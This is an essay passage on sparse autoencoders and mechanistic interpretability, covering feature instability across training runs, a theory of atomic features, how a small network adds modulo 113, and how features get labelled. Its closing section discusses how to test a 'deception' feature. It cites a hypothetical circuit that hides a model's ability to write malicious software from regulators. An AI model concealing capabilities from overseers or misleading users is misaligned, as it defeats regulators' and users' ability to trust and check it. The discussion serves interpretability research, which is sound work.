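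The penalty can favour features that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has one direction for blue and another for square, and its vector for a blue square is (1, 1). An autoencoder with features for blue and square can rebuild this vector exactly by giving each the value 1, with a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with a feature whose direction lies halfway between them can rebuild the vector exactly from that feature alone, with a value of about 1.41, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Leask and colleagues describe the same effect with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination.

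Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that we have found the network's own parts. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) compares such reconstruction to printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting every sheet into ten columns. We could reuse some columns to rebuild many words, but we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

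### The same data, different features

If an autoencoder finds a network's true features, training it again should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained the first two, with 32,768 features each, on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order.

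Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other, choosing the pairs that were most similar on average. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent did. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

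Many of these unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many separate low points, so training can end at different ones. They conclude that autoencoders provide useful ways to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

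Leask and colleagues instead varied the number of features, training eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had lacked some information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar. Other additions made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced existing features, because they repeated what was already there.

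A larger list of features is more complete, but its features may not be basic. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 feature directions of a large autoencoder and trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each one from a small number of more general parts. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When the researchers showed a language model the labels of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time.

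This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but not that they consist only of those parts. The parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, and the description "famous German scientist" fits people other than Einstein. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether a complete list of indivisible features exists.

### The case for stable features

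Counting shared features gives each one equal weight. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. But many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

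Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable features because those are active less often. Labels for the unstable features often referred to fragments of words, whereas stable features more often responded to whole phrases or broader groups of meanings.

The directions of even the unstable features lay in much the same region of the activation space, though they differed from run to run. Similarly, two surveyors could use different axes to describe positions in the same field, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

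Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more ambitious defence. They assume that a model builds its vector for each text x by adding up a few directions from a fixed list:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here a₁ to a_M are the directions, which Peng and colleagues call *atoms*, and z₁ to z_M are their strengths, of which at most K are above zero for any text. The directions must be different enough for us to recover the strengths from the sum, and the strengths must vary freely in every combination of K atoms. They prove that, under these conditions, no other list can rebuild every vector exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A list with fewer than M features would have to use at least 2K of them for some texts. Any list of M features that rebuilds every vector exactly with at most K at a time is the original list, perhaps in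 a different order.

This is consistent with the blue square example, where one combined feature replaced two, because the combined feature works only when blue and square are equally strong. It can't exactly reconstruct (1, 0.5), which points in a different direction, so it can't replace the separate features when their strengths vary freely.

Real autoencoders are usually too small to include every atom, and they only approximate the vectors. Peng and colleagues prove that these autoencoders should still recover the most common atoms, provided the atoms don't always occur together and the autoencoder can use the right number of atoms at once. To test this, they trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two *embedding models*, which turn each text into a single vector so that computers can compare texts. About 70 per cent of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 features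 had a match in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent.

The theory also offers an explanation of why features split. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. An autoencoder with room for only one feature will learn something like "pet". With room for two, it will learn "pet dog" and "pet cat", and the general feature will disappear. With room for three, it can learn all three atoms, so the general feature returns. Peng and colleagues found this pattern with a feature for words that begin with "a". The pattern went away when they let the smaller autoencoders use more features at once, so some splitting may result from allowing too few at once.

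These results make it harder to dismiss features as accidents of training. But the proof assumes that atoms exist, and agreement between autoencoders could have other causes. Peng and colleagues also tested only the final vectors of embedding models, not the intermediate states of a language model as it produces an answer.

There is also an exception that matters for natural kinds. Suppose a model has a feature for mammals with direction m and strength p, and one for dogs with direction d and strength q. Whenever the dog feature is active, the mammal feature is too. Peng and colleagues give an identity for such cases, which here becomes:

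pm + qd = (p + tq)m + q(d − tm)

Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the two sides are equal for any number t. If t isn't negative, the same features are also active for the same texts in both descriptions. The theory therefore determines when the dog feature is active, but not whether its direction is d or d − tm. Kinds nested inside one another, like dogs and mammals, are the ones that have caused trouble for every theory of content so far.

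### Does the instability belong to the tool or the network?

Some of the differences between the features that autoencoders find clearly come from the autoencoders themselves. Paulo and Belrose found that the features matched more closely after longer training and less closely when the autoencoders had more features, although the language model stayed the same. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from features they had chosen, and their autoencoders found the region that contained these features but not the features themselves. So when two autoencoders find different features, that doesn't show that the network has no features of its own.

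But some of it may come from the network. Researchers have found that GPT-2's states for the days of the week form a circle. If the days are evenly spaced around it, we can describe their positions with a pair of perpendicular axes at any angle. The circle would then be a real part of the network, but neither axis would be, and two autoencoders that used different axes could both be right. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports low agreement between autoencoders trained on networks that solve equations from physics, and describes the autoencoders' results as "equally valid decompositions". That seems premature, because two descriptions can rebuild a network's states equally well while only one matches how the network uses those states.

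Williams and colleagues question whether we should expect a single right way to divide a network. A biologist can treat a neuron as one working part or study the membrane channels that make it fire, and both levels are real. They recommend judging each division by how well it helps us explain, predict and change what the network does.

This is sensible advice about mechanisms, but content seems to need something more definite. A printed page divides into both words and letters, but although the word "Einstein" refers to a man, its letters don't refer to parts of him. Similarly, if we can divide a network's Einstein direction into six others, we need to know whether later parts of the network respond to the whole or to the pieces.

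### A network that adds modulo 113

Researchers have answered this kind of question unusually well for one small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network on addition *modulo* 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers tested it on the rest. At first it got the training pairs right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent.

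Nanda and colleagues worked out how it does this. The network turns each number into an angle on several circles. On a circle with *frequency* k, each step from one number to the next is an angle of w = 360° × k/113. The network then combines the angles of a and b, using a rule from school trigonometry and a similar one for sines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. It uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because with only one, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is too big by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, while the right answer has a cosine of 1. But at frequency 35 the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99, so its combined score is much lower.

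The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. This is much stronger evidence for a particular division than an autoencoder's ability to rebuild vectors, because it shows which parts the network uses.

According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), researchers have proposed two ways networks might combine these circles. A "Clock" network adds the angles of the two numbers, as this one does, while a "Pizza" network adds their positions on the circle as vectors. Both can give the right sums, so we have to look inside a network to find out which method it uses.

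### Which number does a token stand for?

Checking all 12,769 sums rules out rival interpretations like quaddition, which differ from addition only in untried cases. But even the full list of answers, together with the algorithm, doesn't determine which number each of the network's input tokens stands for.

The reason is elementary arithmetic, not one of Nanda and colleagues' results. If we multiply every label by the same whole number k from 1 to 112 and take the remainder after dividing by 113, every correct sum stays correct, because ka + kb = k(a + b). No two tokens end up with the same label, because 113 is prime.

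| Ordinary labels | Every label × 2 | Every label × 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 37 + 24 = 61 |
| 100 + 50 = 37 | 87 + 100 = 74 | 28 + 14 = 42 |

The token that the engineers call "3" could therefore stand for 3, 6, 37 or any other number from 1 to 112. The circles don't help us choose, because if we double every label, the same network has circles with frequencies 7, 21, 26, 36 and 39 (treating a circle and its mirror image as the same), and these describe its weights just as accurately. Since all 112 interpretations describe the same weights, no experiment on the network alone could favour any of them.

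The structure does settle which token stands for 0, because only one token leaves every other token unchanged when the network adds it. Once we know what any other token stands for, we can work out the rest.

Naturalness can't single out one of the 112 interpretations, since they all involve the same numbers and the same operation. Putnam's permuted interpretation needed a contrived relation in place of "is on", but doubling the labels requires no such relation. Naturalness does help against stranger interpretations. For instance, the token for n could stand for the remainder when 4ⁿ is divided by 227. The network would then be *multiplying* modulo 227, and "3 + 5 = 8" would become "64 × 116 = 160", which is also correct. Lewis could say that this interpretation is worse because it is more complicated.

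Networks trained to multiply do something similar. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that they multiply by adding exponents, much as a slide rule does, so we can't tell from the circles alone whether a network is adding or multiplying. Earlier researchers had found a mixture of all possible frequencies in these networks, which made it look as though multiplication needed a quite different method. The paper traces that result to a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the right tool, only a few frequencies stand out.

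In practice, the token called "3" stands for 3 because the engineers numbered the tokens that way. If nobody had numbered them, something else outside the network could determine what they stand for. For example, we could connect the network to a device that counts pebbles, so that one token occurred when there was one pebble, another when there were two, and so on. On an account like Shea's, the token that occurred when there were three pebbles could then stand for three if that correspondence explained why the whole system succeeded at its task.

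### How language models add

A language model's words for numbers have many such connections. People write that a week has seven days and that a dog has four legs. If every number word meant twice what it does, these sentences would be false unless we reinterpreted other words too.

Internally, though, language models seem to add much as the small network does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models place numbers on a kind of helix, which circles while moving steadily in one direction, and add them with the Clock method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single addition mechanism for ordinary numbers, months and days of the week. The mechanism's circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, not every 12 for months or every 7 for days.

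Suppose we ask this model which month comes six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the mechanism presumably reaches something like 14, which another part of the model has to turn into February. The intermediate state could represent the number 14, the fourteenth month counting from January, or February itself. The model may produce the same state when it adds eight apples and six apples. To find out what the intermediate state represents here, we would have to look at how the rest of the model uses it, as well as at the mechanism that adds.

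### Labelling a feature "dog"

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it most, and they often have a language model write the label. Plausible labels are easy to get. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues obtained them in a 2025 study even for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Labels can also misdescribe what a feature responds to. Grindrod looked at the features active for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. A language model had labelled one of them as responding to words for physical actions that involve force or effort. But the examples that activated it most strongly included "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", so Grindrod thought it was responding to verbs that go with parts of the body.

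Statistical tests can help remove features that correlate with a category only by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested which of 512 very active features in a small language model carried information about whether film reviews were positive or negative. He compared them with artificial features that were correlated with one another in the same way but had no connection of their own with the reviews, and only 129 passed. The test can't show whether a feature that passed represents approval, cheerful words or good films.

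Interventions can rule out more interpretations of a feature. Suppose a feature is active for texts about dogs, which often mention leads. A researcher can test texts about dogs without leads and leads without dogs, then strengthen the feature and see whether the model starts writing about barking and kennels or about rope and leather. If the results fit "dog", we can reject "lead", along with the idea that the feature merely accompanies dogs and has no effect on the model. Researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude until it kept talking about the bridge and even claimed to be it. These tests are limited because a feature pushed far beyond its normal range may have effects that it never has in ordinary use.

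The choice of direction also affects interventions. In the identity for nested features, moving a vector along d strengthens "dog" and leaves "mammal" unchanged, but moving it along d − tm also weakens "mammal". Two researchers could therefore intervene on what they both call the dog feature and get different results. Before attributing the feature to the network, they should at least check that it reappears when they retrain the autoencoder.

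No intervention can distinguish the label "dog" from a rival such as Quine's "undetached dog part". Researchers can test "dog" against "dog or fox in fog", but the result won't settle which label is right.

Sparse autoencoders can produce features that could be labelled in two ways. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for the name "Lily" and another for women's names in general. The sparsity penalty is lower if only one of them is active at a time, so the general feature may stop responding to "Lily". Engineers call this *feature absorption*. The general feature might represent women's names and fail to respond to one of them, or it might correctly represent women's names other than "Lily". The second label fits its activity better, though it is as odd as "grue". We might prefer the first if the rest of the network processes all women's names alike, but then the choice depends on how the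 network uses its states as well as when the feature is active.

### Labelling a feature "deception"

Some feature labels imply more than others. Suppose a feature is active when a model gives users false answers. It might respond to false statements, to fiction, to role play or just to the subject of lying. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by giving the model a novel, an honest news report about a fraud, and a question it is likely to get wrong by accident. They can then suppress the feature and see whether the false answers stop.

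Even a feature that passed all these tests might not represent deception. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers usually define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief. By that definition, a model can deceive only if it has intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. We could use a weaker definition that requires only misleading answers, but then we could recognise deception from the model's behaviour, and using the label would not commit us to any claim about what goes on inside the model.

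The same label might also cover things we would want to treat differently. Williams and colleagues imagine a circuit that keeps regulators from discovering that a model can write malicious software, another that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that refuses to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. All three conceal information the model has, so a test for concealment would label them the same.

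An interpreter could choose a more modest label than "deception", such as "active when the answer contradicts the model's output in other conversations". Other researchers could check this label without first deciding what the model believes or intends.
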